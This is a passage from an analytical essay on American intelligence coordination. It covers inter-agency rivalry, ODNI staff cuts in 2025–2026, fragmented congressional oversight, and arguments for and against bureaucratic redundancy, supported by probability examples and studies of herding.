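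Fragmentation can also defeat reforms that nobody strongly opposes. Suppose a reform needs the consent of five people, such as a department head, two committee chairmen, a budget official and the president, and each independently agrees to 63 percent of proposals. Only about 10 percent would get all five approvals (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). If only two people had to agree, about 40 percent would pass. These numbers are invented, and the calculation can't explain every failure in the table, because an agency head could have carried out some of the recommendations alone.

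Zegart first planned to compare how well different agencies adjusted to the end of the Cold War. She ran into trouble partly because every senior official and expert she asked said that none had done particularly well. This suggests a shared cause rather than bad leadership at one agency.

The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long disputed her conclusions in a published exchange in 2006 and questioned whether reorganization was the right remedy. The count leaves room for their doubt because it is based on the assumption that the agencies should have carried out every recommendation, when some may have been unwise and rightly ignored. A small change in training also counts as much as a new national director, and the latest studies appeared only months before the attacks. There is also no figure for how many recommendations an ordinary government agency carries out, so nobody can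 say whether 10 percent is unusually low.

When several commissions with different members identify the same problems, the problems are probably real, but the commissions' proposed solutions could still be wrong. In the al-Mihdhar case, the CIA needed to send names to the State Department routinely, which it could have arranged without any new law or official. Organizational structure may still have mattered indirectly, since it gave the CIA's managers little reason to do so.

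### Britain's closer cooperation

Zegart studied the agencies of one government. Foley (2016), in *Why inter-agency operations break down*, compares counterterrorism in the United States and Britain, which faced similar threats from Islamist terrorism. He finds that British agencies work together more closely and generally avoid major turf battles, while American agencies have continued to fight over operations long after September 11.

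Foley's American evidence includes the quarrels between the FBI and the New York police. In September 2009 the FBI was following Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. City detectives asked a local imam about Zazi, and the imam warned him. Foley notes that courts later convicted two more men but that several others may have disappeared. The police had received information about Zazi and used it clumsily, so this was a failure to coordinate rather than hoarding. But it shows why an agency might fear telling another about its investigation.

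Foley attributes the difference between the countries to their political institutions and their agencies' routines. According to Good Authority's summary of the comparison, Britain gives the main counterterrorism work to a few agencies with distinct missions. The Security Service, or MI5, gathers intelligence inside the country but relies on the police to make arrests, so each needs the other to turn an investigation into a prosecution. Several American agencies have overlapping missions and negotiate over them case by case. Their cooperation often depends on whether particular officials get along, and it can collapse when one of them changes jobs. Cooperation in Britain follows more formal routines and depends much less on personal relationships.

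Moe's theory predicts this kind of difference. In 1994 he and Michael Caldwell argued that parliamentary governments can design more coherent agencies because a prime minister with a majority doesn't have to bargain with opponents over every detail. MI5 operated without a statute until 1989. Being able to create or reorganize an agency so easily also makes mistakes easier, and without a statute, MI5 had fewer legal limits than the CIA.

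British agencies have also competed over responsibilities. A branch of London's police led intelligence work against the Irish Republican Army in mainland Britain until 1992, when the government gave the lead to MI5 despite the branch's resistance. British agencies may cooperate today partly because one side clearly lost that dispute, whereas American departments have usually been able to reopen such disputes in Congress.

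The comparison makes it hard to claim that rivalry always prevents agencies with a common enemy from working together. All agencies may still have some urge to compete, and British institutions may restrain it better. Comparing only two countries can't separate the effect of political institutions from those of size or the number of agencies. British secrecy may also have hidden some disputes from researchers.

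A second comparison, in Foley's *Countering Terrorism in Britain and France*, finds that the two countries saw the threat in similar ways after 2001 but coordinated and reformed their agencies differently. If the threat determined how agencies cooperate, the two countries should have become more alike than they did.

Foley is more skeptical of American reform than many reformers are, because the institutions and routines he blames are hard to change. He presents his account as an alternative to explanations based on bureaucratic politics or culture, but he agrees with Zegart that divided government is important. Copying only the British organization chart would not change American routines or Congress.

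### Shrinking the coordinator

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of ODNI, announced a plan to cut its staff. ODNI (2025) put the reduction at more than 40 percent by the end of September and the savings at over $700 million a year. Defense One (2025) reported that the office had just under 2,000 employees in January and about 1,500 by August, and that the plan would bring the year's total cut to about 35 percent. Gabbard called the office "bloated and inefficient." A director seeking the largest possible budget would not have proposed these cuts, but Gabbard may have wanted to please a president who distrusted the office.

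While Gabbard was cutting ODNI, the House Intelligence Committee wanted to expand the office's authority over counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies and stopping leaks. The FBI leads much of this work inside the country. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have created a National Counterintelligence Center. A former Army counterintelligence agent quoted in the committee's *What They Are Saying U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025) said the bill would put a leader inside ODNI who could direct counterintelligence across the government. Another supporter complained that arresting a spy can be a "failure of operational imagination" if there were other ways to use him. This is the old disagreement over whether to arrest or exploit a spy, and the bill would have given more decision-making power to the official who favored exploiting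 him.

In October 2025 the FBI told Congress in a letter that it "strongly" opposed giving ODNI the lead on counterintelligence, according to a New York Times report cited in Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025). Officials at the CIA and elsewhere shared many of the FBI's misgivings, according to two people cited in Latest News Todays' *FBI slams House proposal to grant Tulsi Gabbard leading role on counterintelligence*, a copy of an NBC News story. ODNI and the FBI responded with a joint statement that they were "united" in working with Congress. Gabbard, the head of ODNI, and Kash Patel, the FBI director, were both political allies of President Trump, who had appointed them. Their disagreement is therefore easier to explain by their jobs than by their politics, but personal dislike may also have contributed, since Firstpost's *Gabbard vs Kash Patel round-2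 building up* describes it as their second recent clash.

The final intelligence act became law in December 2025 as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The negotiators' summary, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, divides several counterintelligence tasks among ODNI, the FBI and the Treasury and does not mention the House's center. That omission proves little by itself, but in August 2026 the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still gave joint instructions to ODNI's older counterintelligence center and the FBI. Congress had apparently not put a new center in charge of both.

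Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, acting director with orders to shrink the office further. His first cuts did not affect the National Counterterrorism Center, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. By July, ODNI had lost about 200 people since the start of June and had little more than half its former staff, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Pulte announced a fifth round of cuts hours before the Senate voted on Clayton's nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

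The public pressure for these cuts came from the president and Senate Republicans, not from rival agencies. Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed limiting ODNI to 650 full-time employees, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Senior Democrats accepted that some reductions might be reasonable but warned that large ones could endanger the office's mission. In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, a writer who had helped draft the 2004 law agreed that ODNI had grown too large but argued that the administration was not making the cuts "on the merits." The episode fits Moe's point that an agency's creators can't count on its supporters staying in power.

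Cotton's committee also voted 14 to 3 for a bill that would make some of the changes permanent. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, it would abolish several ODNI offices and councils and move the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department. It would let the NSA correlate, evaluate and disseminate intelligence, the tasks that Congress gave the CIA in 1947. It would also deny the director of national intelligence police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and internal security functions, repeating the ban in the 1947 act almost word for word. One provision supports coordination by confirming that the director may share intelligence with other federal agencies. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August 2026.

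Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, reported in October that Clayton had made sweeping changes to undo his predecessors' work. In November he was trying to bring back former staff, mainly people on loan whom ODNI had returned to their home agencies, according to an NBC News report quoted by Lynch (2026) in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*. Like the Central Intelligence Group in 1946, ODNI borrows many of its people from the agencies it coordinates. A director can send them home quickly because they still have jobs there, but he presumably needs those agencies' cooperation to get them back.

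## Divided oversight in Congress

Congress gave the director of national intelligence little power over the departments, and it divides its own control of intelligence among many committees. An agency that wants to stay independent can often find a committee that wants the same thing.

### Who authorizes, funds and investigates

Congress controls an agency's money in two steps. An authorizing committee examines the agency's work and approves its programs, and an appropriations subcommittee then decides how much money those programs get. The House and the Senate each have committees for both steps, so every federal agency has at least four overseers, as Clinton, Lewis and Selin note in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014).

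The Senate and House intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, are primarily responsible for authorizing national intelligence. The defense appropriations subcommittees handle the intelligence budget. The armed services committees share responsibility for the Pentagon's agencies, and the judiciary committees oversee the FBI's criminal work. Each can hold hearings and investigate within its own subjects.

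Some overlap between committees is unavoidable, because the FBI catches both bank robbers and spies. But overlap also suits members of Congress, who want a say in any issue that could affect their reelection. By 1993 the committees' responsibilities were so tangled that a joint committee had to investigate which committees oversaw which agencies. It telephoned officials in the agencies' legislative offices, checked where executive branch witnesses had testified, and reviewed bills that had gone to more than one committee.

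### Counting the overseers

The Department of Homeland Security is the best-known case. It combined 22 existing agencies or parts of agencies when it opened in 2003, and many of the committees that had overseen them continued to do so. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the department. Clinton and colleagues, the Heritage Foundation's *Politics Over Security* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) give other figures.

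| Period | Committees and subcommittees | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 86 | Heritage Foundation |
| 2004 | 88 | 9/11 Commission |
| 2010 to 2012 | 108 | Clinton and colleagues, from a 2010 radio report; Heritage Foundation |
| 2011–2012 Congress | 92, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The last two rows cover roughly the same years but give different counts, probably because the counters used different rules. The number rose by 4 or by 20 after 2004, depending on which figure is right. The most recent count is more than a decade old.

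These totals also give equal weight to a subcommittee that holds one hearing a year and one that writes the department's budget. When Clinton and colleagues asked the department's executives how many committees actively oversaw their agency, the average answer was seven to eight. That understates the total because the question left out subcommittees, and because executives in different offices deal with different committees. By the Heritage Foundation's count, the much larger Defense Department reported to only 36 committees and subcommittees.

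### Appealing from one committee to another

An agency that loses in one committee can try another. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, testified that intelligence agencies had "frequently, continually bypassed" him by asking the appropriators for money instead. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* describes a satellite program that survived this way. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to kill it, with support from both parties, and the appropriators overruled it both times. The program's cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The public learned of the dispute in 2004 because Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, objected on the Senate floor.

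Secrecy makes such appeals easier. If appropriators fund an ordinary weapons program that the armed services committee opposes, a senator can attack the decision in public and propose an amendment. But few people may even see the figures for an intelligence program, and its critics might have to hold up the whole defense bill to stop it.

The appropriators also have little time to examine what they fund. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defense subcommittee was responsible for about $33.5 billion per member, nearly three times as much as any other appropriations subcommittee. Kit Bond, a vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said the subcommittee usually dealt with the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes." Still, the authorizers sometimes win. A congressional staff member said in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in the previous five years and that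 two of them had been canceled.

Having more committees to appeal to can help a bad program survive. Suppose each committee independently rejects a bad program 70 percent of the time, and the agency needs only one committee's support. The program survives 30 percent of the time with one committee, 51 percent with two and 76 percent with four (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a friendly authorizing committee can't fund a program by itself.

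Separate budgets can also discourage agencies from working together. Suppose a shared database would cost the FBI $10 million and be worth $4 million to the FBI and $12 million to the Department of Homeland Security. The country would gain $6 million, but a subcommittee that considers only the FBI's budget would see a $6 million loss. The department could pay part of the cost, but a different subcommittee funds it and would have to agree.

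A committee also has reason to protect the programs and agencies it supervises, because it loses power if they move to another committee's jurisdiction. Duncan Hunter's House Armed Services Committee, for example, stood to lose influence in 2004 if a new director took control of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. An agency that merges with another or gives up a task may therefore lose a defender in Congress. This argument rests on the committees' incentives, since nobody seems to have counted the joint programs that Congress rejected for such reasons.

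No single committee sees every part of information sharing. Stopping al-Mihdhar would have required the CIA's cables, the State Department's visa and watchlist records, and the FBI's investigators. A committee that examined only one of the three might have missed their failure to share information with each other.

### Inspections and complaints

Congress can influence agencies without inspecting each one. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, visiting offices and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions, then waits for them to complain.

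According to Magazinnik (2020) in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want credit and reelection. Patrols take time and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. Alarms leave the work of monitoring to interest groups and direct members to problems that matter to their supporters. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators will prefer alarms, and that an agency Congress seems to ignore may be quite accountable. But political scientist Joel Aberbach later found that Congress patrolled more than it responded to alarms in the domestic policy areas he studied, according to the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*.

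Oversight that relies on complaints works badly for secret agencies. A worker who sees a dangerous machine can call a union, which can call a member of Congress. But if the CIA withholds a report from the FBI, the citizens at risk don't know that the report exists, and the FBI may not know either. A CIA officer who does know would risk his career by complaining, and could go to prison if he told a newspaper. Congress may therefore learn of hoarding only after an attack has exposed it.

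Outside interest groups are also scarce. Zegart found that only 4 percent of those in a 2008 directory (1,101 of 25,189) dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Congress can still influence an agency without an inspection or a complaint, because the prospect of a hearing could make intelligence officials drop a plan. Officials called this "the threat of the green felt table."

### Knowledge, time and votes

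If outsiders can't alert Congress to problems, it has to rely more on its own inspections. Zegart argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress oversees intelligence less than other policy areas, partly because of how it organizes itself. Her essay from the same period gives much of the evidence, including interviews with more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and staff members.

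Few members know much about intelligence when they arrive. In the Congress of 2009–2010, only 2 of the 535 members had worked in an intelligence agency. By comparison, at least a third of the armed services committees' members typically had military experience. Congress also made it hard to learn on the job. The House limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years on the committee. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 percent of the Senate intelligence committee's members served for ten years or longer, compared with 30 percent on Armed Services. In the House, the shares were 5 and 32 percent.

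Members who do join have little time for the work. They must read classified documents in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members ever did. The Senate committee's full-time staff shrank from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services staff grew by 59 percent.

Overseeing intelligence also wins members few votes. A member of the Agriculture Committee can win subsidies for farmers at home, but a member of an intelligence committee can't tell voters much about what he does. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that nobody on the committee ever gets a bridge built or a road paved. Zegart thinks this explains the term limits, which let members move on to committees that do more for their districts. She doubts the usual explanation, that the limits stop agencies from winning over their overseers, because the armed services committees face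 the same danger and have no limits.

Some of her numbers are less persuasive. The share of Senate committee members who also held top leadership posts fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 33 percent in 2007, but it was only 35 percent in 1977, so 1987 may have been unusual. The House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005 and Foreign Affairs held 104, but hearings are only one way to supervise an agency. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. The data on experience and length of service are stronger evidence because they measure something that Congress could have changed.

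### More committees, less influence

Clinton and colleagues tested whether Congress usually loses influence when it adds committees, which the satellite case doesn't show. They surveyed federal executives about the Congress of 2007–2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. Of the 6,690 executives they tried to reach, 2,225, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of the survey.

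The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policies. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a score from −4 (Congress dominated completely) to +4 (the White House dominated completely). The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from the ranges 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, and 9 or more.

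Across 95 agencies, each step up to the next range in the number of committees was associated with a 0.22-point shift in influence toward the White House. Going from no committees to nine or more would correspond to a shift of about 1.1 points, roughly the difference between "a good bit" of influence and "some." The estimate controlled for the number of policy areas an agency handled, its ideology and its importance to Bush's agenda. It was not very precise, with a standard error half as large as the effect. When the study compared executives within the same agency, the effect was smaller, about 0.07 points per step.

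Clinton and colleagues think it unlikely that the president's influence instead prompted more committees to get involved, because each chamber's rules fix committees' responsibilities in the short term. They also did not find more committees at work where executives said White House involvement was increasing.

The study could not establish why the pattern occurs. Committees may want different things, or they may struggle to coordinate, especially if each leaves the work to the others. In a rough test on 30 agencies, the number of committees still mattered after accounting for the committees' ideological differences, while those differences had no clear effect.

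The study measured what executives believed during one period of divided government and did not measure information sharing. None of the 30 agencies was a specialized intelligence agency, although several were departments that contain one. A weaker Congress might leave agencies freer to hoard information, but a president with more influence could also make them share it.

### The attempts of 2004

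The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" and wanted Congress to consolidate it. It proposed letting the intelligence committees appropriate money as well as authorize programs, which would end appeals to other committees. It also proposed that each chamber choose one principal committee for homeland security.

In October 2004 the Senate voted 73 to 24, according to Zegart, against giving its intelligence committee appropriations power. Every member of the Appropriations Committee voted against the proposal except Mike DeWine, who also sat on the intelligence committee and so would have kept a share of the power. The Senate instead created an intelligence appropriations subcommittee on paper, but it had still never met when Zegart wrote about it in 2011. The House never voted on transferring appropriations power. In 2007 it set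 up a panel that included some intelligence committee members, but the panel could only make recommendations, and the House dropped it after four years.

In 2003, the House set up a temporary homeland security committee and asked it to study House rules. The committee received 22 bills in its early period, while the Judiciary Committee received 59, according to the Heritage Foundation's *9/11 Commission's Executive Focus Ignores Half the Picture*. The Congressional Research Service reported that the temporary committee recommended a permanent one, and the House created it in 2005. But other committees kept jurisdiction over large parts of homeland security. In Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011), a spokesman defended the House Transportation Committee's role by saying it shared the Department of Homeland Security's mission of keeping travelers safe. A spokeswoman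 for the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee said that immigration rightly belonged to him.

In 2014 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, was still holding up a map of the department's overseers and calling it dysfunctional. Jamie Gorelick, a former member of the 9/11 Commission, told his committee that "when everyone is in charge, no one is," according to Defense One's *Why Congress Is the Biggest Obstacle to Stopping the Next Terrorist Attack* (2014). McCaul's own committee would have gained from consolidating oversight. The joint committee of 1993 had considered matching committees to the structure of the executive branch, but decided that the branch should be reorganized first.

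### The case for several overseers

Several committees have more chances to discover an abuse than one does. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing it, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of four will (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). But this advantage disappears if the committees rely on one another to look and each one's chance falls to about 5.4 percent. Below that, the four together are less likely to notice the abuse than a single committee with a 20 percent chance.

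A single overseer may also become too friendly with the agency it supervises. In late 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, leaders of the judiciary committees promoted new limits on surveillance. POGO's *Has Political Spending Defanged Intel Watchdogs in Congress* contrasts them with the Senate Intelligence Committee, which a New Yorker article said treated senior intelligence officials "like matinée idols." In 2015, Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. The case suggests that a second committee can help correct a practice, but it gives less reason to think the committee will discover one, since the public learned of the program from Snowden.

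Before 1976, Congress had few overseers for intelligence, and they did not supervise it closely. Small subcommittees of the armed services committees were nominally responsible for the CIA, but Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. A single committee with its own budget power and expert staff might do much better than those subcommittees. Congress could also give one committee the final decision on intelligence money while leaving others free to investigate abuses. This would give an agency fewer places to appeal a budget cut without reducing the number of people checking its conduct.

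## The case for rivalry and duplication

Several agencies may catch a threat that one would miss, just as several committees may catch an abuse. Defenders of duplication accept that it costs money and causes quarrels, but they argue that a government with only one agency for each task may never find out when that agency is wrong.

### Landau's arithmetic

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government, which administrative reformers usually treated as waste. He described landing safely in an airliner with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that if an organization had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected."

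Suppose a unit misses 20 percent of threats. If three such units look independently, and a warning from any one of them is enough, the chance that all three miss a threat is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Three rather unreliable units can thus form a much more reliable system.

If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared cause, such as a successful deception, blinds all three at once, the chance of a miss rises about sevenfold, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576. Increasing the number of units from three to ten would lower it only to about 0.05, but halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.033. A government that already has three agencies may therefore gain more from making them less alike than from creating a fourth.

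Engineers have found it hard to make backups independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight in 1996. A number too large for the guidance computer made it shut down and hand control to its backup, which was identical and shut down for the same reason. Engineers try to avoid this by having separate teams design the backups or by giving the backups different inputs. Experiments suggest that such systems are safer than identical copies but less safe than fully independent ones would be, partly because designers with similar training tend to find similar solutions. Analysts who went to the same schools and read the same intercepts may also make the same mistakes.

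Adding more units also produces more false alarms. If each of the three units wrongly reports a threat 10 percent of the time, a president who acts on any single warning will face a false alarm 27 percent of the time. Waiting until two units agree cuts false alarms to 2.8 percent but raises the chance of missing a real threat from 0.8 to 10.4 percent, even if the units' misses have no shared cause.

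### When extra protection backfires

People, unlike spare engines, know that they have backups. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, examined the consequences in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) and warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his three main reasons.

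An extra part can destroy the whole system. Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it is about 3.9 percent, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Similarly, each additional agency that knows a spy's name creates another chance of betrayal.

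Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. This might help explain why 50 to 60 people read cables about al-Mihdhar's travel but none of them made sure he was on the watchlist, although overwork could have had the same effect.

The third is overconfidence. The joint that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, one a backup for the other. According to Sagan, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters stopped supporting a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals. This explanation is compatible with Vaughan's view that NASA's procedures muted the engineers' warning.

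The effect of shirking depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each guard keeps 85 or 95 percent of his effectiveness whenever another joins. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

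| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn also lists ways that adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards may run away if they expect to lose, so a larger force may be more likely to stand and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for dangerous tasks. He suggests using mock attacks to find out which effects are stronger.

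A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported Sagan's concerns about shared failures and shirking. Overconfidence did not make security worse by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation helps show what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it can't show whether real guards behave that way.

### When a second agency makes the first work less

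Agencies also have their own aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political principal who decides how many agents to assign to a task, and agents who choose their own policies or effort. A second agent can help when the first wants something different from the principal. It helps less if even one agent already wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agents may then achieve less than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

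A simple example, not taken from Ting's article, shows how this can happen. Suppose an agency that works hard finds a threat 80 percent of the time. It values the discovery at 10, whoever makes it, and will work hard only if doing so brings an expected benefit of more than 4. An agency on its own will do the work, because the expected benefit is 8. If a second agency is already working hard, the first agency's effort raises the chance of discovery only from 80 to 96 percent. That increase is worth 1.6, so the first agency would rather do nothing.

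If neither agency can see what the other is doing, the stable outcome in which both behave alike is for each to work hard 62.5 percent of the time. Each then finds the threat half the time, and the chance that at least one of them does is 75 percent. That is slightly lower than the chance with a single agency, even though the government is now paying for two.

Rivalry can solve this problem. Suppose each agency also receives credit worth 4 for finding the threat, even if the other finds it too. Effort now brings an extra 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, for a total of at least 4.8, so both agencies work hard and the chance of discovery rises to 96 percent. But if an agency gets the credit only when it alone finds the threat, the reward can encourage effort while also giving the agency a reason to keep its clues from the other.

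Ting adds that a principal may not need a second agent if it can take the job away from the first. That threat is weak in American intelligence because departments have powerful defenders in Congress, so duplication may be the more practical way to keep an agency honest.

In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Bendor looked for evidence of useful duplication in public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Washington. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, the transit commission and the regional council had competing ideas about rapid transit, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's plan. In the Bay Area, separate agencies ran trains and buses across the bay. When a fire closed the rail tunnel in January 1979, passengers could still cross by bus.

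These cases show that duplication can work in government, but failures and rival plans are easier to see in transit than in intelligence. Passengers know when a train fails to arrive, and planners can read each other's published proposals, while the CIA can't criticize an FBI assessment that the FBI hasn't shared.

### Advocates, and someone to keep the debate fair

Competing agencies help a president only if he hears a fair debate between them. In a 1972 article, the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy," in which officials with different views argue in front of the president before he decides. He thought this required advocates with roughly comparable information, expertise, staff and influence, as well as time for a real debate and the president's participation. George also wanted the national security adviser to keep the debate fair instead of promoting a policy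 of his own.

The September 1962 meeting about U-2 flights failed this test because the CIA's representative was badly outranked and the national security adviser was himself worried about the flights. Hoarding information also undermines multiple advocacy because an official can't answer an argument that rests on a report he has never read.

In 1976 the government tried competitive analysis, in which separate teams study the same question independently. President Gerald Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought official estimates understated the Soviet threat. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write their own estimates using the government's secret evidence. Some of them studied missile accuracy and air defenses, while the group that became famous as Team B studied Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired Team B.

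Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused official analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The criticism was reasonable, but several of the team's own claims were wrong or lacked evidence. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without using sound, but still suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system that could. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

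Team B's defenders can point to Warsaw Pact war plans, made public after the Cold War, some of which included early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. The official estimates also had errors. A 1989 CIA review found that they had repeatedly overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces.

The experiment gave both sides the same evidence and let them judge it separately, as a good contest should. But the organizers chose outsiders who already thought the estimates were too mild, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized the team for representing only part of the range of opinion. Choosing people for their conclusions gives them a shared source of error, even if they argue freely. A better experiment would have included a team that suspected the estimates were too alarming.

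### Permanent dissent in Israel

Before the war of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service dominated national assessments and held that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft. After the war, Israel tried to make dissent a permanent part of its intelligence work. It strengthened intelligence research outside the military, and military intelligence created a small unit to argue against its own assessments.

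In 2007 Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the service's research division, wrote that the unit's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and that their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and major decision makers. Such access would meet part of George's condition about influence. Kuperwasser knew the unit well, but he was judging a reform within his own service. The unit's memos are secret, so outsiders can't count how often they corrected an assessment.

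The unit still existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel, so a devil's advocate can't guarantee a warning. The unit may still have prevented other mistakes, which the public would seldom hear about.

The unit may be less effective because everyone knows its job is to disagree. The National Academies distinguish genuine disagreement from the kind managers create through devil's advocates or red teams. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who played devil's advocate. If the same is true of intelligence analysts, agencies with different experience may challenge each other better than a unit ordered to disagree.

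### How analysts herd

Genuine disagreement can disappear when people see what others think. In *Intelligence Failures*, Garicano and Posner (2005) used organizational economics to examine the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and agencies' shared but mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. More sharing might have helped before September 11, but it could make failures like the one over Iraq more likely by encouraging herding, in which people follow others' conclusions instead of adding what they know.

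Reason's *We Want… Information* uses an experiment by the economists Angela Hung and Charles Plott to explain the problem. Participants drew marbles from one of two urns, one with mostly light marbles and the other with mostly dark ones. Each person looked at a marble privately and then guessed aloud which urn it came from. If the first two people guessed "dark," a third who drew a light marble could sensibly decide that their two marbles outweighed his one and also guess "dark." Nobody would then learn what he had drawn. This is called an information cascade, a subject reviewed in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

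Suppose two-thirds of the marbles in the light urn are light, and two-thirds in the dark urn are dark. Eleven people each draw a marble from the same urn and put it back. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced guesses the urn that matches the color of his own marble.

| What people see before guessing | Chance that the majority guess is wrong | Chance that the last person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
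| Nothing but their own marble | 12% | 33% |
| Earlier guesses | 20% | 20% |
| All 11 marbles | 12% | 12% |

Seeing earlier guesses helps the last person to guess but hurts the group, while seeing the marbles helps that person without hurting the group. This supports distinguishing between sharing raw evidence and sharing judgments. An agency that shares a judgment too early may lead others to keep quiet about evidence that points the other way.

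Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 38,115 forecasts of company earnings on Estimize, a website where users could see one another's predictions. Users who looked at others' forecasts relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of all forecasts was less accurate. Users also followed influential forecasters, who were no more accurate than the rest.

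People who choose to look may already know less, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment that hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. These users made a blind forecast, then could see the others' forecasts and revise their own. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 stocks, less accurate for 2, and tied for 1. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the consensus was more accurate 64 percent of the time when users couldn't see others' estimates. Estimize then made blind forecasting its normal practice.

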